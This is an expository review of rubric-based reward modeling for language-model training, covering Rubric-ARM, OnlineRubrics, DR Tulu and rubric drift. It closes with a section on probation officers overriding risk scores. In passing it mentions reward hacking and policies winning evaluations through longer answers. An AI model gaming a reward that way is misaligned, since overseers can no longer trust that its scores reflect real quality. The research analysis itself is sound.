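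## Training a rubric writer and a judge together: Rubric-ARM

A rubric writer can also learn from its results. If a judge using the writer's criteria picks the preferred answer, the writer earns a reward, and training makes similar criteria more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the judge in the same way in their system, Rubric-ARM, which they describe in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

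### One reward for two models

The writer and the judge both start as Qwen3-8B. The writer reads only the prompt and produces a rubric. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, comments on each criterion, and names the better answer. Training maximizes the chance that this verdict matches the preference label:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(o = o^{\star})\right], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(x;\theta_r), \quad o \sim \pi_j(x, y_1, y_2, r;\theta_j)$$

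Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the rubric, $o$ is the verdict and $o^{\star}$ is the label. The parameters of the writer and the judge are $\theta_r$ and $\theta_j$. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

In the sick child example, the writer receives the parent's message but neither answer, so it can't tailor the criteria to a winner it has already picked. It might write "sends the family to emergency care" or "uses a calm tone", and in either case both models earn the same reward if the judge then chooses B.

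Before this training, both models learn to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgments from public datasets. One of these datasets is UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4, so a "correct" verdict can mean agreement with GPT-4. Xu and colleagues report no expert review of the rubrics.

### Why the models take turns

Rubric-ARM trains the judge and the rubric writer in turn, so that neither has to learn from a model that is itself changing. It trains the judge first, with one stored rubric per prompt, then freezes the judge and trains the writer. It goes through this cycle three times, using GRPO and new data each time.

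Rubric-ARM trains the judge first because a weak judge gives the writer unreliable feedback. Suppose the judge is right 50% of the time with a useless rubric and 60% of the time with a good one. If it gives one verdict per rubric, the good rubric receives a higher reward than the useless one 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and a lower reward 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). If the judge were right 90% of the time with the good rubric, these figures would be 45% and 5%.

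Xu and colleagues make a similar argument about the variance of the training signal. With a fixed rubric, the variance of the judge's gradient is $p(1-p)\lVert u_j\rVert^2$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct verdict and $u_j$ is the direction in which a correct verdict pushes the judge's parameters. The writer's gradient has an extra term, because different rubrics lead to different chances of success:

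$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_r) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}_r\left(p(r)\,u_r\right)$$

The paper proves that the writer's signal is noisier early in training, provided that its gradients are not much smaller than the judge's. It calls this assumption mild but doesn't report measuring the gradients. The proof compares the two phases only with each other, not with simultaneous training, which no experiment tests either.

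Under GRPO, the writer samples six rubrics per prompt and learns only from prompts where those rubrics lead the judge to different verdicts, because otherwise all six get the same reward. The judge's training has no such constraint, and when rubrics are often poor, the judge may get higher rewards by relying on them less.

### Benchmark results

Xu and colleagues tested the system on ten sets of answer pairs. The baseline is the OpenRubrics pair of models, which learned only by imitation. "Precise IF" is a part of RewardBench v2 that tests exact instructions:

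| System | Average | Average, majority of five verdicts | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics pair | 70.1 | 73.0 | 34.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 76.2 | 41.9 |
| Rubric-ARM, writer trained first | 72.4 | 74.9 | 24.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, no format reward | 72.6 | 75.5 | 25.6 |

The format reward gives the judge extra credit for commenting on every criterion before it decides. This is the only part of the reward that concerns how the judge uses the rubric, and it doesn't check whether the verdict follows from the comments.

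Both ablations lower the average by more than two points, but about three quarters of each drop comes from Precise IF. On the other nine tests, training the writer first lowers scores by only 0.8 points on average. The order of training seems to matter, but less than one would think from the overall averages.

The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from having a rubric. Measuring that would require a comparison with a Qwen3-8B judge trained on the same labels without a rubric.

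### Policies trained with Rubric-ARM

Rubric-ARM's verdicts are useful for training. Xu and colleagues had it compare pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both orders, kept the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed, and used them to train the same model with DPO. The trained model scored 57.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.9 when the OpenRubrics pair supplied the verdicts. With style adjustment, the gap was larger, at 59.5 against 53.1. Both Rubric-ARM scores were also higher than earlier results for this model with Auto-Rubric and Skywork. On IFEval, it scored 80.4, less than a point above the model trained with the OpenRubrics pair.

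Used as the reward in GRPO training, Rubric-ARM raised the policy's average across seven scores from 46.8 to 55.4. RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length before deciding, raised it to 52.3. No human raters compared the policies' answers.

### Scoring single answers and breaking ties

A pairwise judge is awkward to use with GRPO, which needs a numerical reward for every answer. Rubric-ARM compares each sampled answer with one reference answer, once in each order, so the reward can only be 0, ½ or 1. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the alternating training but has the judge score one answer at a time. Six of its eight researchers also worked on Rubric-ARM.

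Scoring answers separately with yes-or-no criteria produces many ties. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and each answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one. Two answers then get the same score 32% of the time. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, yes-or-no scores tied on 29% of pairs from InfoBench and 26% from IFBench. When they had GPT-4.1-mini write rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judge, the combination averaged 71.3% when comparing answers but only 42.1% when scoring them separately, which is worse than guessing on most of the tests. Ties probably explain much of this drop.

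Rubric-ARROW replaces each yes or no with a margin:

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}$$

These are the probabilities that the judge model assigns to "true" and "false" for criterion $k$. If two answers both advise taking the child to hospital, but the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.99 for the clearer one and 0.70 for the vaguer one, the margins are 0.98 and 0.40. The rest of the weighted sum stays the same.

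On InfoBench, the margins put the preferred answer first in 98 of the 140 tied pairs, but on IFBench they did so in only 68 of 115. Jiang and colleagues compare the margins with random probabilities, which also overturned many correct verdicts. Compared with a fairer baseline, tossing a coin only when the yes-or-no scores tie, the margins raise accuracy from about 78% to 84% on InfoBench, but only from 70% to 71% on IFBench. A margin also measures how sure the judge is that a criterion is met, rather than how well the answer meets it.

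To train the judge from preference pairs, the system scores each answer several times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the other answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns one if it is below. If the true gap between the answers is $\Delta$ and individual scores vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a reward is

$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

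where $n$ is the number of scores per answer and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta = \sigma$, going from one score to four raises this chance from 76% to 81%. The writer earns a reward if its rubric ranks the pair correctly, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1 on the tests in the table above, compared with 69.3 before reinforcement learning. The 73.1 is slightly below Rubric-ARM's average, but Rubric-ARROW produces a score that a developer can use directly. A policy trained with Rubric-ARROW using GRPO averaged 65.4 on six scores, compared with 63.0 for one trained with Skywork.

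### Whether the rubric changes the verdict

*C2* includes the rubric-free comparison that the Rubric-ARM experiments lack. It trained judges from Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs without rubrics, then gave them rubrics that the original models had written. The Tulu3 judge's average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8%, while the Qwen3 judge's rose from 74.7% to 75.6%.

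Most of these rubrics barely changed the probability that the judge assigned to the correct answer. To find out whether the judges were ignoring rubrics altogether, the researchers had GPT-5 rate several rubrics for each pair, and selected 300 difficult pairs with at least one good and one bad rubric:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
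| Rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

These judges respond to rubrics, and a bad rubric can mislead them. But the model writing the rubrics had seen both answers, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A rubric could therefore be rated "good" because it hints at the preferred answer. For example, a rubric for the sick child that asks for "a brief answer that starts with the hospital" practically describes answer B. The same problem may explain why rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu3 judge's average from 55.0% to 70.4%. Those rubrics could have conveyed which answer the larger model preferred as well as its criteria.

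The C2 method itself uses misleading rubrics as training examples. It measures how far the original model favors the labelled answer over the other:

$$m = \log p(\text{preferred}) - \log p(\text{rejected})$$

A rubric counts as helpful when its margin is above both 0 and $m_0$, the margin without a rubric, and as misleading when its margin is below both. The system keeps the most helpful and the most misleading of 16 rubrics per pair. The writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to disregard misleading ones.

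*C2* reports averages of 58.3% with Tulu3 and 78.5% with Qwen3, about three to four points above the rubric-free judges. When the share of bad rubrics in the 300-pair test rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. Training without the misleading examples hurt performance more than removing either the trained writer or the trained judge. This suggests that training can make a judge less likely to follow bad rubrics, although *C2* counts a rubric as misleading only because it moved the model's judgment away from the label.

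A judge can also respond to the rubric without considering the answer closely enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that kept the conversation and rubric fixed and replaced the answer with one that should get the opposite verdict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. This small judge didn't have Rubric-ARM's training, but the result shows that putting a rubric in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge checks the answer against it.

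*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can also change depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. Rubric-ARM's judge reads the whole rubric at once, so its comment on emergency care might depend on whether the next criterion concerns fluids or tone.

### The gap between human and model-written rubrics

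A better test uses rubrics that contain no information about the answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which superficial features often favor the wrong one. Human experts wrote a rubric for each pair using only the instructions. According to *Rubricon* (2026), the preference labels come from people, and the pairs come from datasets such as HelpSteer3.

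Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, gave the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rubrics from several sources:

| Rubric | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Written by Rubric-ARM's writer | 52.0 |
| Written by the judge itself | 59.0 |
| Support Vector Rubrics (SVR) | 82.8 |
| Written by human experts | 83.1 |

Human-written criteria raised the judge's accuracy by 28 points, so it can evidently follow a rubric. Criteria it wrote itself raised accuracy by less than four points. Sun and colleagues argue that models tend to list general virtues such as clarity, which both answers may have, while people name the specific mistake in one answer.

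GPT-OSS-120B was slightly less accurate with Rubric-ARM's rubrics than with no rubric, and Rubric-ARM with its own judge scored 48.6%, about the same as guessing. A faulty setup is unlikely to be the reason. Sun and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but they measured slightly higher scores for Rubric-ARM on the chat parts of RewardBench than Xu and colleagues had. Rubric-ARM did worst on safety questions, at 28.8%, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. The rubric writer may also have learned wording that works mainly with its own judge.

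SVR does not write new criteria for each prompt. A language model looks at preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and lists criteria that separate the two answers, which builds up a bank of about 1,000. A small network then selects six for each prompt, and the system computes

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the prompt, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $z_i$ is the judge's comparison of the two answers on that criterion. A positive $F$ favors the first answer. Training focuses on pairs that the system gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin, as a support vector machine does, and adds new criteria to separate them.

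SVR's accuracy depends heavily on a trained scoring formula that a reader of the six selected criteria wouldn't see. When Sun and colleagues kept those criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, only about five points above the result with the judge's own rubrics. SVR also learned from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but SVR may still have learned the same annotators' preferences. The bank did work with other judges, though. Accuracy averaged 80.6% across five judge models, compared with 57.4% without a rubric.

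### What preference accuracy measures

Accuracy on new pairs measures the writer and judge together. High accuracy is good evidence that they can predict the labels, which may be all a developer needs from a reward model, but it is weak evidence that the criteria are valid, meaning they describe what makes an answer better.

SVR and the human rubrics show why. Their accuracy is almost identical, but on 26.8% of the pairs one was right and the other wrong. Both were wrong on 3.7%, close to the 2.9% expected if their errors were unrelated. In one case, a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. SVR's criteria about structure and coherence favored an answer that only gave suggestions, while a human criterion requiring a revised text correctly favored the answer that supplied one. In another case, the human criteria rewarded completeness and favored an email full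 of things the user hadn't asked for, while SVR favored the short one.

A preference label also doesn't record which criteria the winning answer met, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Rubric-ARROW's judge could wrongly credit answer B with explaining the cause and still earn its full reward, as long as B's total was higher. The reward model could therefore be accurate about which answer is better but mislead anyone using the rubric to diagnose faults.

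Training could also make the rubric describe the judge's own habits. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* reports that a rubric revised by a language model drifts toward that model's own standard, even when the model isn't rewarded for this. Rubric-ARM rewards its writer for any wording that leads one particular judge to the label, so a similar drift seems likely.

The missing tests would be easy to run. Xu and colleagues could remove the rubric, or swap in one from an unrelated prompt, to see whether the trained judge's accuracy falls. If the judge still chose answer B with a rubric about tax returns, the medical criteria would have played little part in its choice. They could also replace "sends the family to emergency care" with "reassures the parent" and check whether the judge switches to answer A. A switch would show that the judge follows the rubric, but a physician would still have to decide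 which criterion is right.

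## Adding criteria while the model trains: OnlineRubrics

Rubric-ARM's writer is given only the prompt, so its criteria can't respond to habits that a policy picks up during training. OnlineRubrics, which Scale AI released in October 2025, is designed to respond to those habits. The method, described in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), starts with a human-written rubric. At every training step, a language model compares answers that the policy has just produced and adds criteria.

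### From two answers to a new criterion

For each prompt, the system pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a reference policy. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair with the existing rubric, lists the differences that matter, and turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with positive weights. A second step merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria, and GRPO uses the weighted sum as the reward. The new criteria last for only one training step, after which the system returns to the human-written rubric and compares fresh answers.

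Suppose one answer about the child who is hard to wake contains the invented drug dose and another doesn't. o3-mini could add a criterion such as "gives only established doses", but it would first have to detect that the dose is wrong. Its instructions also forbid criteria that aren't based on either answer, so if neither the rubric nor any sampled answer mentions a hospital, OnlineRubrics won't add a criterion about going to one.

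A model makes all of these comparisons, with no expert involved. Auto-Rubric's model had a label showing which answer was better, but o3-mini has to judge without one which differences are improvements. Rezaei and colleagues started from rubrics written by human annotators and used human ratings to help choose the grader, but they report no expert review of the added criteria. At eight criteria per prompt, three passes through their training data would produce about 80,000, too many for experts to read.

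### Why missing criteria distort training

One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and two answers both mention it. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The other adds that the calcium carbonate produced is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. Rezaei and colleagues consider the first addition useful and the second irrelevant, but both answers score 9/9, so GRPO can't favor either. If a new criterion gave 3 points for saying that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, the scores would be 12/12 and 9/12, and GRPO would favor the first answer.

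Their formal argument treats true quality $U$ as a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, while the reward $R$ includes only those in the rubric:

$$U = w_E^\top f_E + w_I^\top f_I, \qquad R = w_E^\top f_E$$

Here $f_E$ holds the verdicts (0 or 1) on the explicit criteria, $f_I$ holds those on the implicit criteria that the rubric lacks, and $w_E$ and $w_I$ are their weights. Let $g_U$ and $g_R$ be the gradients, the directions in which $U$ and $R$ would push the policy's parameters $\theta$. The paper proves that

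$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The first factor measures how much the probabilities of answers change when the parameters change. The second is the total size of the missing criteria's weights. $U$ and $R$ differ only by the contribution of the missing criteria, which cannot exceed that total. Each true criterion that the system adds therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

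This works only if the new criterion belongs to the true set. A spurious criterion of weight $v$ changes the last factor to $\lVert w_I \rVert_1 + v$, so adding a good criterion and a bad one of equal weight leaves the ceiling unchanged. The limewater example accidentally illustrates this risk. Sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the reaction isn't specific to carbon dioxide, and the new criterion would reward a false statement. A chemist comparing the two answers would probably have caught the error.

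### Gains over human-written rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts, with an average of 10.4 human-written criteria each, and 1,864 expert prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with an average of 18. They tested it on another 819 prompts, grading the answers only on human-written criteria. Two of the baselines also add criteria to the human-written rubrics. One adds the same general requirements to every prompt, and the other has o3-mini propose criteria after reading a single answer.

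| Reward during training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| 1–10 rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written, plus general requirements | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
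| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with untrained model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous policy | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The paper reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone, the largest on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Much of that gain seems to come from longer answers, because the length-adjusted win rate rose by only 2.4 to 3.5 points. The general requirements, which never changed during training, did about as well on the length-adjusted measure as one version of OnlineRubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, accuracy rose from 36.2% to at most 38.1%.

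The benefit of comparing pairs also varied by measure. On the human-written criteria, OnlineRubrics scored at best 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than the version that read single answers, so most of the improvement there came from having extra criteria at all. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, it scored about five to seven points higher than that version. Rezaei and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences.

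Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no role in training, also compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubrics. On general prompts, it chose the OnlineRubrics policy's answers up to 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the policy trained on human-written rubrics alone. This is encouraging after the reversals Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine, but Gemini was told to consider depth and level of detail, while the judges in the medical study had to count false claims. No human experts compared the policies' answers.

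The choice of reference policy made little difference. Comparing with the previous policy gave slightly better results on most measures, but comparing with the untrained model produced a policy that Gemini preferred more often on expert prompts (61.0% against 56.5%). Comparing with the untrained model should reveal habits that have built up slowly, since the previous policy already shares them. Yet comparing with the previous policy worked just as well, even though it is almost the same model as the current one. Random variation between answers may therefore supply most of the useful contrasts.

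### What the model added

One expert prompt asks for an economical way to make a particular ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a simple industrial chemical, and for the hazards involved. The human-written rubric has 20 criteria, including penalties such as −10 for proposing a geometrically impossible molecule. After comparing answers with those of the untrained model, o3-mini added 13 more. Some would probably be useful to a chemist, such as those asking for procedures to monitor the reaction and purify the product. Another requires the answer to stay in one language. Someone writing a chemistry rubric would be unlikely to think of that, but the developers had anticipated the problem and instructed o3-mini to watch for language switching.

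Several of the added criteria overlap with the original rubric. For example, the human author had already given 5 points for starting from glyoxal, and o3-mini added 4 for the same thing. The step that removes duplicates compares the new criteria only with each other. The additions were worth 43 points, compared with 51 for the positive criteria in the human-written rubric, so almost half of the available credit came from o3-mini's criteria.

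Many of the criteria that o3-mini added across the datasets were general. A language model sorted them by theme, and large groups concerned reproducibility, practicality, clear organization and resistance to gaming. These aims are reasonable, but they resemble the general virtues that Sun and colleagues criticized in other model-written rubrics.

### Search results and a limited set of criteria in DR Tulu

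A month after OnlineRubrics, *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to deep research, where a model searches the web and scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. Criteria for such reports often depend on facts that the rubric-writing model lacks, so before training, the system runs searches on each question and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write a set of permanent criteria. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the sampled reports for a question, including what the policy found in its own searches, and adds criteria that reward new strengths or penalize new faults.

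Access to search results made the criteria more specific. A model classified 52% of the criteria added during training as stating what a report should contain, rather than just naming a topic to discuss, compared with 22% of the criteria written without search.

Unlike OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu keeps added criteria from one step to the next. To limit the list's growth, it drops any criterion on which all the reports score the same, then keeps the remaining criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviation. This favors criteria that separate the current answers, even if others matter more. In the sick child example, suppose 15 of 16 answers recommend emergency care and eight use bullet points. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}} = 0.24$ for the emergency criterion and 0.5 for the bullet-point criterion, so the system would rank bullet points higher. Permanent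 criteria are exempt from this ranking, which is a good reason to make safety requirements permanent.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on four research benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for the best earlier open model and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. But the evolving criteria account for only a small part of this score. Training the starting model to imitate research sessions generated mainly by GPT-5 raised its average from 31.9 to 53.9, and reinforcement learning added the rest. In a separate comparison, training without the evolving criteria lowered the average by at most two points, although the gap widened as training continued.

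In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper. The rubric initially had one criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers began to contain irrelevant Python code. GPT-4.1 added criteria against it, and the code became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric. A one-item rubric is easy to improve on, but few people writing a rubric for a literature survey would have thought to prohibit Python code.

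### Testing whether a criterion is needed

Neither system checks whether a new criterion makes answers better. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) check this in *Rubrics on Trial* by writing answers to test each proposed criterion. They revise the rubric before training the policy, not during it, but their tests address the same risk of adding unnecessary criteria.

The system starts with an empty rubric. In each round, a language model proposes a new criterion or splits an existing one. The model then writes an answer that meets the proposed criterion and all the existing ones, and makes the smallest edit that breaks only the proposed one. If a comparison favors the original answer over the edited one, the criterion passes the first test.

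This test alone would accept too many criteria. For the question "Which is a prime number: 21, 27 or 29?", suppose the proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Removing those steps leaves only the answer, 29, which looks worse because it has no explanation, so the criterion passes the first test. In the second test, the model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3". It then edits this answer to include two steps. The edited version is no better, so the system rejects the criterion.

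A criterion that rewards advising fluids for the sick child might fail in the same way. The best answer without that advice would tell the parent to leave for the hospital immediately, and adding the advice might not improve it. A criterion requiring the hospital referral should pass, because even the best answer without one would be dangerous.

The tests stand in for training a separate policy on every candidate rubric, which would take far too much compute. Yang and colleagues prove that rubrics can be ranked in the same order as training would rank them by taking the starting model's answers that satisfy each rubric and averaging their quality. The proof assumes that training makes the policy satisfy the rubric completely and otherwise changes the policy as little as possible, which rules out most reward hacking. The tests also differ from the proof in using single pairs of answers instead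 of averages.

Comparing answers seems better than comparing the rubrics' wording. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric in 40% of cases when it read only the rubrics, and in 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy each one. Human reviewers might also miss this kind of criterion if they read only the rubrics.

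The finished rubrics also predicted preferences more accurately. These are averages over nine sets of answer pairs:

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written in one attempt | 71.1% |
| Revised by comparing rubric texts | 74.3% |
| Best competing method (ChaseTail) | 76.0% |
| Revised with the first test only | 76.1% |
| Revised with the second test only | 77.3% |
| Revised with both tests | 79.2% |

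When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the rubrics as rewards, it scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 57.4 for ChaseTail's rubrics and 54.1 for rubrics written in one attempt. With Qwen3-4B, the advantage over ChaseTail was about one point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the criteria, wrote the test answers and compared them, so a criterion that matches its own biases could pass both tests. The researchers acknowledge that the comparing model may misjudge answers it can't verify. Experts could judge some of the test pairs instead, which would be easier for them than deciding whether a criterion sounds sensible.

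### People also change their criteria

Human evaluators revise their standards too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine software practitioners to create automatic checks for a language model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. The participants could choose or write criteria, and graded answers as good or bad. The researchers found that people needed criteria to grade answers but also had to grade answers to discover their criteria, and they called the resulting changes "criteria drift".

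Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Others realized that they hadn't decided what to do with hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. If a tweet contained "#Nike", a second participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while a third wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign.

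This is good evidence that a fixed rubric can fail to capture what its author wants, though the study was small and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because their criteria depended on the answers they saw. Teachers also revise their rubrics when they encounter common mistakes, and may then regrade earlier work.

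The same finding gives weaker support for letting a model revise the rubric, because the participants changed criteria while working out what they themselves wanted. o3-mini can detect a difference between two answers, but it can't determine whether a physician who saw that difference would change the rubric. The proper-noun example also shows that people may lower their standards to match what the model can do, so not every human revision is an improvement.

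### Keeping a changing rubric comparable and on course

If the rubric changes, scores from different stages of training no longer measure the same thing. Suppose answer B in the sick child example contains the invented dose, and a new criterion with a weight of 1.0 rewards answers for avoiding such doses. The same answer's score then drops from 0.57 to 0.43 (1.7 out of 4.0). *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics problem about a rectangle. At step 50, the rubric mostly checked results. By step 350 it required particular equations, and by step 700 it had separate criteria for setup, optimization, justification, final value and presentation.

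This doesn't disrupt GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt at the same step, because OnlineRubrics grades all of those answers on the same criteria. But developers can't use the training reward to see whether the policy is improving or to decide which checkpoint to keep. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards didn't always perform best on outside benchmarks.

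A fixed test makes scores comparable again, which is why Rezaei and colleagues tested their policies on human-written criteria that never changed. *RARE* (2026) measured the effect of one revision more directly by continuing training from the same checkpoint with the old rubric and with the revised one, for three styles of video production. The revised rubric's average lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. But a fixed rubric can't detect the new faults that led to the revision, so developers also need judges who see no rubric.

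The more serious objection is that added criteria may gradually move the reward away from what the experts meant. Shan and Shao warn that such systems can also become dependent on the model doing the evaluation. For example, if o3-mini is biased toward a certain style, it may add criteria that reward that style, and the policy's next answers will use it more. OnlineRubrics discards the added criteria after each step, so a bad one can't remain in the rubric, but o3-mini can keep proposing it.

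Keeping the experts' criteria permanently is the simplest safeguard, and both OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu keep their initial criteria. However, the glyoxal example shows how much added criteria can dilute them. *AMARIS* (2026) combines fixed "anchor" criteria with an adaptive set and limits their total positive weight to 5 points, so if the anchors use 4, the adaptive criteria can share only 1. The revising model's instructions also include a warning that drastic changes can destabilize a policy that is learning well.

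*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy and rewards it partly for staying close to an existing rubric, with a judge model scoring the similarity from 0 to 10. This discourages arbitrary criteria, but it could also discourage the most useful additions. For example, a criterion about invented doses bears little resemblance to a rubric that never mentions doses. The researchers also tested a version without an existing rubric, which removes this protection against arbitrary criteria.

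*MetaRubric* (2026) allows smaller changes. It keeps the rubric fixed within each stage of training. After each stage, it gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails and clarifies ambiguous wording without changing the core meaning. It also uses separate validation cases. This should limit drift, but rewording alone can't add a requirement that the experts forgot.

All of these safeguards compare the new criteria with an earlier rubric or rely on a model's judgment. To check whether the new criteria match what experts want, developers could show physicians a few hundred of them, each with the two answers that prompted it, and ask which answer they prefer and whether the criterion explains why. This would give a reasonable estimate of how often the model adds a wrong criterion, and repeating the check later in training would show whether the error rate is rising.

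## Offender risk assessment: professionals who override the score

Asking physicians to review new criteria tests only the criteria. Probation services can also test their officers' judgment, because they have long records of cases in which an officer disagreed with a scored instrument and can look up who was later arrested.

### Overrides and structured judgment

An actuarial instrument adds up points for listed risk factors and converts the total into a risk level. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 factors covering criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes. A total of 0–5 points means low risk, 6–9 low/moderate, 10–12 moderate and 13–18 high. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), common in Canada, works similarly. Both allow the professional to override the result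 and assign a different level. A federal officer who thinks a score of 4 understates the danger can supervise the person as high risk if a senior officer approves.

In structured professional judgment, the professional decides the overall level of risk without adding up ratings, so there is no total to override. A clinician using the HCR-20, a guide to assessing the risk of violence, rates 20 factors, of which ten concern the person's history, five their current condition and five their future circumstances. The clinician then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high. A judgment of high risk doesn't require a set number of factors, and one can be enough. This is implicit aggregation with a human expert as the judge, except that the expert also records a rating for every factor.

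### Arrests after an override

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, followed 58,524 people for a year after their first PCRA assessment. Officers overrode 9.4% of the risk levels, and only 2% of those overrides were downward. Many people went straight to the highest level:

| Level from the PCRA score | Arrested, level unchanged | Arrested, officer raised level to high |
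|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

The people whom officers judged to be high-risk despite their scores were arrested about as often as others with the same original level. If the officers had correctly spotted high-risk people whom the score missed, the last column would be near 32%. The pattern for violent offenses was much the same.

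Closer supervision might have prevented some crimes. Officers made 3.1 contacts a month with low-risk people they had moved to high, compared with 1.1 for those they left at low. People with overrides also received more treatment. But to explain the results alone, supervision would have had to cut the arrest rate from 32% to 4% in one group, 11% in another and 21% in the third, matching the rate for the original risk level each time. The scores were more likely about right, although supervision could have hidden a small difference in risk.

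Most people kept their original risk level, so the overrides reduced predictive accuracy only modestly overall. Based on the study's counts and arrest rates, the AUC for the whole group fell from about 0.70 to 0.67, with ties between risk levels counted as half.

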